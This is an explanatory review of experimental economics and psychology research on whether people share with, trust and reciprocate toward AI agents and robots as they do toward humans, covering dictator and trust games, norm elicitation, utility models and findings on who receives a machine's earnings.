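# Do human fairness judgments change when the affected parties are AI agents?

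## What counts as treating an AI agent fairly, and how is it measured?

Since the early 1980s, economists and psychologists have used small games with real money to measure how fairly people treat one another. Players often share with strangers and repay kindness, and many reject a very low offer even though refusing costs them money. Newer experiments replace one of the people with an AI agent, meaning a software system or robot that takes part in an exchange or receives a share, whether or not it has any welfare. Researchers want to know whether people's fairness judgments change as a result. The answer matters for building people's values into systems that serve both humans and AI agents.

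Suppose a university department has eight hours of computing time to give out tonight. An allocator, an AI system that divides resources among parties, decides which jobs run. A doctoral student needs six hours before a thesis deadline. A lecturer's personal AI agent requests four hours to organise a conference. Another AI agent, which maintains the department's literature database, requests five, and nobody in particular is waiting for its results. If the allocator puts the database agent last every night, has it treated anyone unfairly? If it puts the lecturer's agent last, who is wronged, the agent or the lecturer? Such requests are no longer unusual. Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI now offers $20-a-month subscribers personal agents that can send email and make purchases, a service one of its executives calls "compute-heavy".

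### Roles and kinds of evidence

An AI agent can have several roles in such a case. As a recipient, like the database agent, it gets a share but has no say in the decision. As a bargaining counterpart, it makes offers or responds to them. As an AI delegate, it decides on behalf of a particular person (the principal), who also loses whatever it loses. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, with 3,552 people playing two-player games. An AI agent can also be a victim, when someone insults, cheats or damages it. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave*, an article on rudeness to AI assistants, treats it as obvious that an insult does not hurt the assistant and focuses on harm to people, for instance if users become rude to human staff too.

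Results about one role do not automatically apply to another, because shortchanging an AI delegate takes money from a person, while shortchanging the database agent may take money from no one. It is also unclear whether money is the right thing to offer a machine. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, whether various parties need or desire money. The average was 82.6 for humans and 25.8 for machines, but it rose to 64.6 for the statement that machines behave as if they desire money because someone programmed them that way. Money therefore seems a tolerable stand-in for whatever an AI agent pursues, provided participants believe that the agent pursues something.

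Researchers collect three kinds of evidence: what people do with money at stake, what they say is fair, and what they think others would find appropriate. Von Schenk and colleagues prefer the first kind because survey participants may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, and stated intentions toward machines do not always match behaviour once money is involved.

That is a good reason, but choices with money at stake are hard to interpret. A player who gives an AI agent nothing may think the agent has no claim, or may simply want the money. The department's allocator has no stake in the outcome, so the judgment of an uninvolved person is closer to what its designer needs. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) asked people to choose on behalf of others because a personal stake can bias someone's view of what is fair. It also asked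 what "should be done" and avoided the word "fair", which tends to suggest equality and help for the needy but not the benefit to the group. Two surveys about AI agents could therefore get different results just because their questions are worded differently.

### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Since the recipient cannot retaliate, a player who cared only about money would give nothing. Between people, the average gift is about 28% of the sum, according to a meta-analysis that *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* cites. With an AI agent as recipient, researchers can measure how much of that generosity remains when no person is visibly on the other end.

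The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to punish the proposer, who loses $8. *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* reports that proposers typically offer about 40% and that responders are likely to reject offers below 20%. Proposers presumably offer more than people give in the dictator game because they fear a veto. Comparing the two games can therefore help show whether a person offers an AI agent a decent share out of fairness or only because the agent can refuse.

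The trust game measures reciprocity, the habit of repaying kind or unkind acts at a cost to oneself. A first player sends some money to a second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. In an example from the teaching site EconPort (2006), both players start with $10. If the first sends everything, the first has nothing and the second has $40, and any return between $10 and $30 leaves neither worse off than at the start. In *The determinants of trust*, which drew representative samples from six countries, people sent 6 units out of 10 on average, and only 5% sent nothing. The amount sent doesn't measure trust alone, because a generous person might send money without expecting any back. *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* tested this with a version in which the receiver could not return anything, and participants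 sent significantly less.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the partner nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. If an AI agent can be relied on to cooperate, its partner's choice reveals whether they will match it for $3 or exploit it for $5. Von Schenk and colleagues trace research on human–machine cooperation back to Robert Axelrod's computer tournament in the 1980s, in which programs played this game repeatedly. The winning program, tit-for-tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its partner's previous move.

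### Norm elicitation

Norm elicitation means paying people to predict how socially appropriate others will rate an act. Krupka and Weber (2008) introduced the method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Their 115 respondents read about a person with $10 to divide and rated each of the eleven whole-dollar divisions on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenter drew one division at random and paid $5 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. Respondents therefore had no reason to report a private opinion or look generous. The researchers scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Keeping $9 and giving $1 averaged −0.71, and the equal split averaged 0.90.

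The ratings predicted behaviour. Krupka and Weber also described a version in which both people start with $5 and one of them may give to the other or take. The possible final sums are the same as in the giving version, but respondents judged taking more harshly. For a final division of $8 and $2, the most common rating was "somewhat inappropriate" when it meant giving $2 and "very inappropriate" when it meant taking $3. If people weigh money against appropriateness, more of them should choose the equal split in the taking version. This happened in a separate group who played for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18 of 49 chose the equal split in the taking version, compared with 6 of 33 in the giving version.

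A norm in this sense is the set of ratings people give to all the available acts. The most approved act can stay the same while approval of the others rises or falls, and a survey that asked only for the fairest division would miss that change. The results also seem to depend little on who answers. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, obtained the same norms from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties. This is mildly reassuring for studies in which a machine takes one of the roles and only humans answer the questionnaire.

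*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) applied norm elicitation to AI with 2,658 participants in the UK and the US. Participants rated divisions that a language model made on a person's behalf in the dictator game, and then rejections of offers in the ultimatum game when a language model stood in for one of the players. Because the models acted as delegates, the ratings bear on what an AI agent may do for its principal, not on what anyone owes an AI agent as a recipient.

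The method relies on a shared norm to give respondents something to agree on, but the subject is so new that people may have no settled norm about sharing with a database agent. The bonus rewards agreement whatever its source, so a respondent without a norm to go on could guess that everyone else will apply the rule for humans. Identical ratings for human and AI recipients might therefore reflect a real norm or the absence of one. Also asking the same people for their own opinion, with no bonus for matching, would help to distinguish the two cases.

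### Weighing a partner's payoff against one's own

An average gift mixes several motives. To separate them, von Schenk and colleagues fitted a model in which a player values an outcome as

u = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

where the weight w depends on the situation:

w = α (if behind the partner) + β (if ahead) + γ (if the partner has acted kindly) + δ (if the partner has acted unkindly)

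Terms that do not apply drop out. A player with w = 0 is purely selfish, and one with a negative w would pay to make the partner poorer. A player with a positive w will pay at most £w / (1 − w) to raise the partner's payoff by £1. A negative α indicates behindness aversion, the dislike of having less than one's partner. A positive β indicates aheadness aversion, the willingness to give up money to help a partner who has less.

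In a made-up example, a player with β = 0.25 chooses between keeping £10 while the partner gets £2, and keeping £8 while the partner gets £6. The selfish option is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0 and the generous one 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5, so the player keeps the £10. If the partner has just done the player a favour and γ = 0.10, the weight on the partner's payoff rises to 0.35. The selfish option is then worth 7.2 and the generous one 7.3, so the player shares. If the partner has instead been unkind and δ = −0.10, the weight falls to 0.15, the options are worth 8.8 and 7.7, and the player keeps the £10.

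To estimate the four numbers, the researchers gave each participant 30 choices between two divisions and paid out one at random. Some participants chose as dictators. Others chose in a reciprocity game, in which the partner moves first and either takes a fixed outcome or lets the participant choose. Letting the participant choose is kind when the partner gives up a better payoff and the participant gains. It is unkind when the fixed outcome would have been better for the participant and worse for the partner. Because every first move is either kind or unkind, γ and δ can both include some general goodwill toward the partner.

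The model is useful for studying AI agents because it can show which part of fairness weakens. A drop in β means that people no longer mind having more than their partner, and a drop in γ means that they no longer return favours. Either would lower the average amount shared. However, the model assumes that the partner's payoff goes to somebody. When nobody collects what an AI agent earns, the second term is only a number on a screen, and a low w may show only that the participant understood this. Estimates of β toward machines depend heavily on who gets the money.

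### Rules for dividing among others

The department's allocator is not a player and needs a rule for weighing one party's gain against another's. Under an equality rule, the allocator picks the division with the smallest gap between the parties. Under a total-benefit rule, it picks the one with the largest sum, and under maximin, the one in which the worst-off party has the most. A prioritarian rule gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. Gates and colleagues credit the philosopher John Rawls with popularising maximin and cite the economist John Harsanyi as a defender of something close to the total-benefit rule.

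Suppose A has 4 units and B has 9, and an allocator can give one of them a benefit worth 5 units to A or 6 to B. A simple prioritarian formula adds the square roots of the two parties' totals, so each further unit a party gets counts for less. The table shows the outcome of each choice in this case and in a second one, where the benefit is worth only 1 unit to A and 7 to B.

| Benefit | A and B afterwards | Total | Worst-off has | Gap | Gain in square roots |
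|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to A | 9 and 9 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| +6 to B | 4 and 15 | 19 | 4 | 11 | 0.87 |
| +1 to A | 5 and 9 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 0.24 |
| +7 to B | 4 and 16 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the total is higher if B gets the benefit (19) than if A does (18). A prioritarian would still choose A, because raising A from 4 to 9 increases the square root by 1.00, while raising B from 9 to 15 increases it by only 0.87. Maximin and equality also favor A. In the second case, a prioritarian would choose B, because 7 units for B outweigh one unit for A. Maximin would still favor A, however large B's benefit became. An experiment that used only the first case could not distinguish prioritarians from people who follow maximin.

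Neither case distinguishes maximin from equality, but an example from Gates and colleagues does. Two guests must share one of four drinks. The first would give them 3 and 4 units of enjoyment, the second 5 and 8, the third 4 and 11, and the fourth 2 and 12. The first drink is the most equal, although both guests would enjoy the second more. The second is best under maximin, and the third has the highest total benefit. Participants who chose on the guests' behalf followed maximin most closely. They moved toward total benefit when told they were players themselves.

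If A is an AI agent, the calculation requires decisions that are easy to overlook when both parties are human. One is the agent's moral weight, or how much its gain counts compared with an equal gain to a human. If the prioritarian multiplies A's 1.00 by anything below about 0.87, the first case favours B instead. Maximin ignores the size of gains, so the decision there is whether an AI agent can be "worst off" at all. If A's 4 units are hours of computing time and nothing goes well or badly for A, then leaving A with 4 leaves nobody in a bad position. The square-root rule also depends on where zero is. If both parties start with 100 more units, the same benefits of 5 and 6 favour B. Researchers can at least argue about what having nothing means for a person, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a piece of software.

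### The "computers are social actors" hypothesis

Experiments with AI agents often test, directly or indirectly, an idea from the 1990s. The communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves proposed that people apply to computers, out of habit, the social rules they apply to other people, even while denying that a computer warrants it. Nass et al. called this the "computers are social actors" paradigm. Taken literally, it predicts that people in the games will share with an AI agent, punish it and repay it just as they would a person. The machine penalty, which is how much worse people treat a partner when they believe it is a machine, would be zero.

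The founding evidence concerned politeness. A computer taught each participant some facts, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People soften a judgment when the person they are judging asks for it, and participants appeared to do this for the computer. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, but each condition had only about ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 in both conditions.

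Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new to them. She also suggests that participants who were used to networked devices may have assumed the first computer could see what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. Both of her averages are close to the higher of the two original figures, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, but ratings from samples three decades apart are weak evidence for choosing between them.

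It is uncertain how far these findings extend to current AI agents. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but expects the hypothesis to hold for chatbots and language models, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original work typically involved single encounters with fixed-rule computers, whereas today's systems are personalised and carry information from one encounter to the next. Politeness also differs from fairness, because a participant gives up money to make a $3 gift but not to give a kind rating.

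A proper test also has to hold the partner's behaviour constant. If an AI agent plays worse than the human it replaces, people may treat it worse for that reason. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which covers 162 studies, included only comparisons that matched human and machine partners on performance. In one of these, a robot and a human evaluator of the same height gave feedback on a speech from the same script. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rival prediction, based on the threshold model of social influence. Under this model, people react automatically in the same way to humans and machines that behave equally realistically, but their deliberate social responses are weaker when they believe they face a machine. Dividing money is usually deliberate, so on this view people should treat machines worse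 than humans in the games, even if they are still polite to computers.

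## Do people share less with AI agents than with other people?

On average, people share less with AI agents than with other people, at least when they give something up and get nothing in return. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies of robots, chatbots and virtual characters. They sorted people's responses into 23 types, five of which relate to fairness, and estimated how responses to machines differed from responses to humans for each type.

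| Response | Difference (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner at some risk | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic economic behaviour, meaning choices that anticipate the partner's | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
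| Agency attribution, or seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |

Hedges' g is the average response to machines minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much responses vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If gifts followed a bell curve, a g of −0.65 would mean that about 74% of people giving to a human gave more than the average gift to a machine. In *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, Chen, Hu and Zhai (2023) asked Chinese students to divide an imaginary 100 yuan. The gifts had a standard deviation of about 20 yuan, so a g of −0.65 would be a difference of 13 yuan. People give one another about 28% of the sum in the dictator game, so a machine would get about 15%.

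Differences were near zero for behavioural trust and strategic economic behaviour. For trust, the data were about 13 times as likely if people treat humans and machines alike as if they do not, and for strategic behaviour about 4 times. Someone who trusts a partner or plays a strategic game well may earn more, whereas someone who gives money away in a dictator game gets nothing for it. People seem willing to treat a machine like a person when they may gain from the exchange, but less willing to give it money for nothing in return. In a trust-game experiment with 539 participants, Upadhyaya and Galizzi found that people returned less money to bots than to humans. This is consistent with that interpretation, because the person returning money moves last and has nothing further to gain.

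Chen and colleagues cite ultimatum-game experiments with conflicting results. De Kleijn et al. found that people offered the same share to every type of opponent, while Hsieh et al. found that people offered less to robots. An average effect near zero can hide such differences between experiments.

People also attribute less agency to machines than to other people. This gap is about as large as the gap in sharing but much less consistent. It was large when people met the machine face to face and not statistically significant when they dealt with it through a computer. People may share less with machines partly because they see them as less capable of intention, but these averages aren't enough to establish that.

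The nine studies behind the −0.65 estimate agree reasonably well with one another, and even the weak end of the interval is close to a medium effect. However, nine is a small number, and not all of the studies concern money. The category also includes, for example, how far people adapt to a partner's perspective in a joint task. Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they checked neither the estimate for prosocial behaviour nor the one for moral engagement. They also searched only peer-reviewed work in English. If researchers who found no difference were less likely to publish, the true gap is smaller.

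A bigger concern is the kind of machine studied. The literature search ended in February 2024, and no study using generative AI met the criteria. Most of the agents followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants interacted with them only once. Of the studies that reported a location, 50 took place in the United States, 18 in China and 12 in Japan, and none took place in Africa or South America. The estimate is a good benchmark for how Western and East Asian participants treated an earlier generation of machines, but applying it to a personal agent that someone has used every day for months is a guess.

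### What people give to robots

Chen and colleagues had 18 students each divide an imaginary 100 yuan once with a human and once with a robot, after watching a ten-second video of each recipient. The students gave the human 27.5 yuan on average and the robot 10.6. This gap is somewhat larger than the pooled estimate, but the sample was very small and no real money was involved.

A follow-up experiment made the gap disappear. The researchers warned some participants that too small a share would leave the human penniless, or the robot without maintenance, so that its owners would scrap it. These participants gave the robot 34.4 yuan and the human 32.3, while those who got no warning gave 10.6 and 30.5. The groups again had only 18 people each, and participants could guess from the warning what the experimenter hoped to see. Still, the warning barely changed gifts to humans. A plausible explanation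 is that people already assume a human can use the money but need a reason to think a robot can.

In *Sharing electricity over money*, Potinteu, Said and colleagues asked outsiders how a person and a robot should share resources. They describe an emerging expectation that robots should get electricity ahead of money, perhaps because it is easier to imagine a robot needing electricity. Results also depend on who, if anyone, collects the machine's share, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*.

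*Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) has the largest set of robot recipients. In the study, 451 students in India and the Netherlands saw pictures of 18 commercially available robots and made a separate decision about each one. The robots ranged from the very humanlike Sophia to a robot dog and several purely mechanical devices.

The amounts depended heavily on how the researchers set up the game. Students playing with imaginary money offered about 48% of the sum. A different group, playing for €10 or ₹250 in real money, offered about 35%. Their payout depended on one of their 18 decisions, picked at random. In a final version, also with real money, the researchers first asked whether participants wanted to give a given robot anything, and only those who said yes chose an amount. The average fell to 18%. Indian and Dutch students behaved similarly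 throughout, once the analysis allowed for differences in how they saw the robots.

Dev and colleagues compare these offers with earlier meta-analyses of gifts between humans and conclude that people give to robots much as they give to other people. We should be cautious about this because their experiments included no human recipients, so the benchmark comes from different people answering different questions. Taken at face value, 35% would mean that people are more generous to robots than to each other, which is hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. The fall to 18% suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a question like "how much would you give this robot?" assumes that participants will give something, and many went along with it until the researchers explicitly offered the option of giving nothing. These data don't show how much the same change would have reduced gifts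 to humans.

### Does real money make the difference?

The drop from 48% to 35% is not evidence of a machine penalty, because people also become less generous to other people when the money is real, provided there is enough of it. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had 1,195 UK residents divide £1 with another person and found no significant difference in generosity between real and hypothetical money. When they raised the sum to £5 with a further 308 participants, those playing for real money became more selfish.

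Participants in hypothetical experiments also often don't realize that there will be no payment. Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested several wordings on another 299 people and found that only about 30% of those who read the word "hypothetical" understood this. When the instructions asked people to imagine the situation, about 10% did. Some of the generosity and some of the meanness toward robots in unpaid experiments may therefore come from participants who thought they were spending real money.

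*Human versus robot recipients in dictator games*, a thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, reports four studies in which the recipient was a human, a robot, a computer or an object such as a rock. Once giving cost participants real money, they gave more to humans than to any other recipient and treated robots no differently from rocks. This held in Indian, British and other Western European samples.

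### Less generosity, or no obligation at all?

Offers to the non-human recipients in the thesis clustered at nothing and exactly half. This matters because different patterns of giving can produce the same low average. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would give a human half of £10 and the other 40 would give nothing, for an average of £3, while a robot gets an average of £1.50. All 60 givers may have cut their gift to £2.50, or 30 of them may still give £5 while the other 30 give nothing. The value of g would be about −0.8 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, so we can't tell from a pooled estimate like −0.65 which happened.

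A simple model makes the contrast clearer. Niszczota and Antoniou describe players who care about money but pay a psychological cost for falling short of a social norm, which in the dictator game is the equal split. For a sum of £10,

u = money kept − γ × (£5 − gift)²

where γ measures how strongly the player feels the norm. The best gift for such a player is £5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. With γ = 0.5 the player gives £4, with γ = 0.25 the player gives £3, and at 0.1 or below the player gives nothing. If people felt the usual norm toward robots but more weakly, γ would be lower, and we should see many offers slide down to £4, £3 or £2. If they thought the norm did not apply, the cost would vanish altogether and they would go straight to zero. The model is too smooth to explain why so many people give exactly half, but it shows what a merely weaker norm ought to look like, and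 the offers in the thesis do not look like that.

Offers between humans also cluster, so clustering alone doesn't settle the matter. In the experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, more than 60% of people gave another person exactly half and about 10% gave nothing. The better evidence is that replacing the human recipient with a machine changes how many people give, but the amount they give stays roughly the same. In the thesis's pooled data, the recipient's identity affected whether participants shared at all, while a concern for equality that applied to every recipient determined how much they gave when they did.

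The results from Dev and colleagues agree. When asked first whether to give, participants said yes in 38.8% of cases, and the average gift across all cases was 18% of the sum. So when participants gave, they gave nearly half on average (about 46%). They also tended to give to all 18 robots or to none of them.

The comparison with rocks, unlike the clustering, can test whether people give less as the recipient becomes less like a person. If they did, a robot should get more than a computer, and a computer more than a rock. The thesis found no such pattern.

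In the experiments by Dev and colleagues, participants gave more money to robots they found more likeable, even when the money was real, so they did draw distinctions among machines. But the likeability score included whether the participant would want to own the robot, and participants rated each robot immediately before deciding what to give it, so the higher offers may partly reflect the robot's appeal as a product. In the real-money version where participants named an amount, robots that looked or seemed human were not significantly more likely to get anything once the analysis controlled for likeability and usefulness.

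Some participants give half of their money to a rock, though presumably none of them think the rock has a claim to it. Some may misunderstand the game, a possibility that Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) raise about gifts to computers in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*. Others may want to please the experimenter, or may divide things equally out of habit. The thesis offers weak evidence for habit, because participants divided losses differently from gains with every kind of recipient, including objects. In its fitted model, this difference comes mainly from a dislike of losing less than the recipient, which makes little sense when the recipient is a rock.

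A positive average offer to an AI agent is evidence that people think they owe it something only if it exceeds what they would give to an object. And if people are making a yes-or-no decision, an average of 15% is a poor measure of the moral weight they put on a machine's gain, because hardly any participant chose that amount.

I would put a fairly high probability on the yes-or-no account for robots in one-off games with strangers.

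 Nobody has yet run the comparison with rocks for an AI agent that a participant knows and uses.

### When giving costs nothing

One recent experiment seems to show equal treatment. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) reports that 500 people recruited in the United States discriminated against AI agents no more than against humans. The researchers had expected more discrimination against AI agents.

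Participants saw a cloud of dots for a second and a half and judged whether there were more or fewer than a stated number. The true count always equalled that number, so neither answer was right. The researchers then told each participant that a partner, either another person or an AI agent, had done the same task. The partner was fictional. Participants chose how many points the partner would get for giving the same answer as them, and how many for giving the other answer. In a made-up example, they might choose between awarding 7 points either way and awarding 10 for agreeing but 4 for disagreeing. The points would supposedly become money for the partner, and participants never awarded any to themselves.

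People favoured partners that agreed with them. On a scale from −12 to 12, where 0 means no favouritism, the AI group's three scores averaged 3.5, 1.3 and 3.0. The human group's scores were almost the same, with an estimated difference of 0.05 and an interval from −0.52 to 0.61. Participants' trust in and familiarity with AI made no detectable difference. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that agreement on the dots shaped people's choices more than the partner's identity did.

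This does not contradict the evidence from dictator games, because the scores measure how much better an agreeing partner does than a disagreeing one, not how much an AI agent gets compared with a human. A participant who thought AI agents deserve less than humans, whether or not they agree with the participant, could have produced the same score as one who thought they deserve the same. Participants never had to choose between a human and an AI agent or give up any money. The experiment is good evidence that people extend a minor social bias to machines when doing so costs them nothing, which is roughly what the "computers are social actors" hypothesis predicts. The thesis rejects that hypothesis only for decisions with a real cost.

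The design has weaknesses. The researchers assigned people to the human or AI version by the day they took part, and were deliberately vague about what an AI agent would do with money. Thirty-two participants doubted that the partner existed or questioned the story about paying an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

There is more direct evidence that it matters whether people have to give up something of their own. In an experiment by Nijssen et al., which Chen and colleagues cite, people divided resources with robots more equally when the resources belonged to someone else than when they were their own. If this holds for current AI agents, dictator games overstate how readily people would put an AI agent last when they have no stake in the outcome, as with the university department's computing time. But the dot experiment is no closer to that case than dictator games are,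 because giving points to its AI agent took nothing from anyone, whereas every hour the department gives the database agent is an hour the doctoral student can't use.

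## Does it matter who receives what the AI agent earns?

Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 experiments in which people played games with machines. In 132 of them, the researchers didn't tell participants who would receive the machine's earnings, so participants had to guess. In 14 others, participants were told that the machine itself earned the money, and in five they were told that nobody did. Only nine experiments had a human beneficiary, meaning a person who receives what the AI agent earns. In seven of these, the beneficiary was someone with no part in the game, and in two it was the machine's programmer.

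To test whether this matters, the researchers recruited 1,198 people in the United States. Of these, 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. The researchers randomly assigned the decision makers to six treatments. In one, the partner was another person. In the other five it was a machine, and these treatments differed only in what the decision makers were told about its earnings. In four of them, the earnings went to the programmer, went to another participant who had no part in the game, stayed with the machine, or went to nobody. In the fifth, as in most earlier experiments, the instructions didn't mention the earnings.

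In each treatment, about 50 people played the dictator game and 100 played the reciprocity game. Each participant made 30 choices. The table combines both games and shows how often participants picked the division that paid them less (the non-selfish choice).

| Who gets the partner's money | Non-selfish choices |
|---|---|
| The partner, a human | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 24.3% |
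| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| No information | 14.5% |
| The machine keeps it | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

Telling people that a human would receive the machine's earnings closed about 70% of the gap between how they treated a human partner and how they treated a machine whose earnings went to nobody. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was the programmer, who had done some work for the money, or a stranger who had done none. When people were not told who would receive the money, they treated the machine almost the same as when they were told it would keep the money.

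The programmer in this experiment was one of the researchers, who put the money into the research budget. In the treatment where nobody received the money, it presumably stayed with the researchers too. Generosity therefore had much the same financial result in both treatments, but people were two and a half times as likely to be generous when the instructions mentioned a programmer. They were responding to the idea of a person receiving the money, and a mention in the instructions was enough to suggest one.

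A gap of about six points remains between a human partner and a machine with a human beneficiary, even though a person gets the money in both cases. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that putting a machine between two people makes the recipient seem more distant. Dvorak and colleagues also found that people treat a person worse when an AI delegate acts for that person. The six-point gap is less certain than the larger gaps. Von Schenk and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but one person's 30 choices are not independent. If individual rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a gap of this size between two groups of 150 people would be only about twice its standard error.

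The paper's effect sizes do not fit its percentages. It reports a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.07 for the 5.6-point gap between a human partner and a machine with an uninvolved beneficiary, but values above 1 for the gaps of 15 to 21 points. Gaps three or four times as large should not produce d values more than 14 times as large. A d of 0.07 would also require a standard deviation of 80 percentage points, but a rate between 0 and 100 cannot have one much above 50. Calculated from single choices, d is about 0.13 for the uninvolved beneficiary, 0.15 for the programmer and between 0.38 and 0.54 for the treatments without a named human beneficiary. Using each person's average over 30 choices would raise all of these values but would not explain the mismatch.

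The machine was an anonymous program. In the reciprocity game it imitated the first moves of human players, so its play gave people no reason to treat it worse than a human. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* first appeared online in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. A participant today might have a clearer idea of what an AI agent is and which company profits from it.

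### What people would pay to help the partner

In the model of weighted payoffs introduced earlier, the clearest drop is in β, the weight that participants put on their partner's payoff when they are ahead. It was 0.35 toward a human, 0.24 when an uninvolved person received the machine's earnings and 0.25 when the programmer did. In the three other treatments it was between −0.01 and 0.05.

A weight of β means that a player who is ahead will pay at most β / (1 − β) pounds to give the partner £1. For a human partner, this is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54p. For a machine whose earnings go to a person, it is 32p or 33p. (The paper gives 53p and about 31p, presumably from unrounded estimates.) In the remaining treatments, it ranges from 5p down to −1p, where −1p means paying a penny to take £1 away from the partner. On average, people minded being ahead of a machine only if they knew that a person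 would receive its money.

The weight that players who are behind put on their partner's payoff, α, hardly changed when a machine replaced the human. It was −0.07 toward a human, so a participant who was behind would pay 6p or 7p to take £1 away from the partner. Toward machines it lay between −0.12 and 0.04. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind whoever the partner is, and write of a "general envy toward machines". The estimates support a weaker claim, that people who are behind put little weight on the partner's payoff in either direction. The weight was already near zero toward a human, so it had little room to shrink toward machines.

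The goodwill people seemed to show a human partner disappeared when no person stood to gain, but it is harder to tell whether they also stopped returning favours to such a machine. A kind first move by a human added 0.13 to the weight people put on their partner's payoff (γ). Without a named human beneficiary, γ lay between −0.06 and 0.01. But an unkind first move by a human also added 0.10 (δ), when a wish to punish should have made δ negative. Only the difference of 0.03 depends on how the human behaved, so people barely distinguished kind from unkind moves even when their partner was human. The rest looks like general goodwill toward a partner who has made a move, or like a difference between the people who played the two games, since nobody played both.

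### Three types of player

Because averages can hide differences between people, the researchers also used a statistical model that groups participants by similar choices. Three groups fitted the data best. The largest, with 41% of participants, dislikes being ahead and rewards kindness. Another 28% are mildly altruistic or selfish and share little. The remaining 31% count as spiteful in the model because they put a negative weight on the partner's payoff whether they are ahead or behind.

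With a human partner, 73% of participants disliked being ahead and 11% were spiteful. When an uninvolved person received the machine's earnings, 58% disliked being ahead and 15% were spiteful. When the programmer received them, the shares were 52% and 21%. Spite was more common when the machine kept its earnings (41%) or nobody received them (55%). The published totals imply that only about a fifth of participants in the three treatments without a named beneficiary disliked being ahead.

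This result fits the view that many people apply their usual standard to some partners and drop it altogether for others. It doesn't prove that view, because each participant met only one kind of partner. The 73% and the 52% come from different groups of participants, so the study could not observe anyone changing their standard between partners.

The word "spiteful" may also be misleading. Spite means paying to make someone poorer, but von Schenk and colleagues report that when no person received the machine's earnings, only a small fraction of participants gave up money either to help the machine or to reduce its payoff. This makes it hard to believe that most of them were spiteful. A likely explanation is that the model assumes people sometimes choose at random, so someone who almost always takes the better-paid option can look as if they also enjoy the partner's loss. Bruhin, Fehr and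 Schunk (2018) sorted people playing with human partners in a similar way, and found a group that put a large negative weight on the partner's payoff when they were earning less than the partner but were merely selfish otherwise. Many of the people who seem spiteful toward machines may also be merely selfish, and ignore the machine's payoff.

### Where players think the money goes

Participants who had no information about the machine's earnings tended to form a convenient view of where the money went. After the game, they wrote down what they thought had happened to it. The most common answer, given by 41.9%, was that nobody received it. Only 3.8% thought it stayed with the experimenter.

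The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people, who answered the question without playing and so had no selfish choice to justify. Just 18.2% said nobody received the money, and 21.4% said it stayed with the experimenter. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players wanted to believe the money disappeared because this let them keep more for themselves without feeling guilty.

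Self-serving belief is a natural explanation for this large difference, but players gave their answers only after making their choices. Some may have kept the money first and thought of the excuse when asked, in which case the belief didn't cause the behaviour. The two surveys also used different people to classify the written answers, and the players had spent several minutes looking at payoffs, which may have made them think about the question differently from someone who had only read the rules. Asking some players before the game and others after it would help show whether the belief or the choice came first.

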